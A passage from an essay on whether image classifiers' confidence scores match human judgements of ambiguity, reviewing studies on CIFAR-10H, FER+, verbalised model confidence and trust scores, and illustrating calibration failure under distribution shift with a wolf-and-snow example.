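If confidence matched human judgements of difficulty, people could at least use it to find the images they would want to check themselves. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested this with eight networks and two sets of images that many people had labelled, CIFAR-10H (the CIFAR-10 test images) and FER+ (faces labelled by emotion). A correlation of 1 would mean that people always disagreed more about images with a lower MSP.

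| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People who labelled each image | About 50 | Up to 10 |
| Rank correlation between low MSP and human disagreement | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Images on which the networks agreed but people did not | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Of these, images that most networks got wrong | 8 of 5,044 | 103 of 1,195 |

The figure of 50.4% exaggerates the problem, because a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement. If each of 51 people had a 2% chance of a careless answer, 64% of images would have at least one dissenting vote even if none were ambiguous, which matches the actual share. Disagreement was concentrated in certain classes, such as deer and cats, so carelessness cannot explain all of it, but many of the images with a dissenting vote may be clear.

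The networks made only eight errors on 5,044 images, which is good reason for their high confidence. Singh and Pakrashi reply that this defence works only when the correct labels are known, and deployed systems make decisions without them. But a low error rate on a benchmark is still evidence about similar images. Their objection is stronger for FER+, where the correct label is a majority vote. If six people see sadness in a face and four see a neutral expression, a network that assigns "sadness" a probability of 99% matches the benchmark label but badly misrepresents how people see the face.

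Training partly explains the mismatch. A network that learns only the label "deer" gets no information about how many people hesitated. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) trained networks on the distribution of human votes instead. The correlation between the networks' uncertainty and human uncertainty rose from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on a set of noisy photographs, but stayed below 0.1 on a third set.

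Networks and people agree better about what makes images hard in general. Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, generated 36,000 images at three levels of difficulty, for example by hiding more and more of a dog. In 80% to 90% of sets of three, most networks got a harder image right only if they also got the easier ones right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% on the three levels would do the same in 80% of sets even if its errors within each set were unrelated. The test also measured whether the networks' labels were right, not how confident the networks were.

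The confidence a model states in words can be even less informative. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four multimodal language models judged whether images were real or synthetic. The models' average stated confidence was between 6.4 and 6.8, near the top of the scale, while people averaged 5.18. All four models were less accurate when they stated higher confidence.

### The defender's reply

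One could argue that the scores were meant to predict errors, not to justify trust. Even scores with "trust" in their names usually have this purpose. In *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) judged their GradTrust score by whether higher-scoring predictions were more often right, as Jiang and colleagues did with the Trust Score.

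This reply works as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose a wildlife camera photographs equal numbers of wolves and huskies, with 90% of the wolves and 10% of the huskies in snow. A classifier that uses only the presence of snow, and gives every prediction an MSP of 0.9, is perfectly calibrated. An operator who can tolerate a 10% error rate has no practical reason to object to it.

In winter, every animal stands in snow, and the classifier labels them all "wolf" with an MSP of 0.9. Half the labels are wrong. The high scores don't reveal the errors, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs might also miss them, because the camera had already photographed both animals in snow. Someone who knew that the classifier relied on snow could have predicted the failure. Knowing a classifier's reasons can therefore help predict errors in conditions for which nobody has labelled examples yet, so the defender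 cannot dismiss those reasons as irrelevant to the scores' purpose.

Many people would object to a bail classifier that based decisions on race even if it were always accurate, so detecting errors would not address their objection. A defender of the scores can accept this and propose that reviewers check a model's reasons before deployment, after which the scores rank its predictions. That is reasonable if the reviewers can establish that the model never uses a forbidden feature. It is less satisfactory for a model like the newsgroup classifier, which may label one message by its content and another by its header. Reviewers could not reject the model for its bad reasons without also losing the predictions it makes for good ones, and an MSP of 0.953 for both messages would not help anyone distinguish them.
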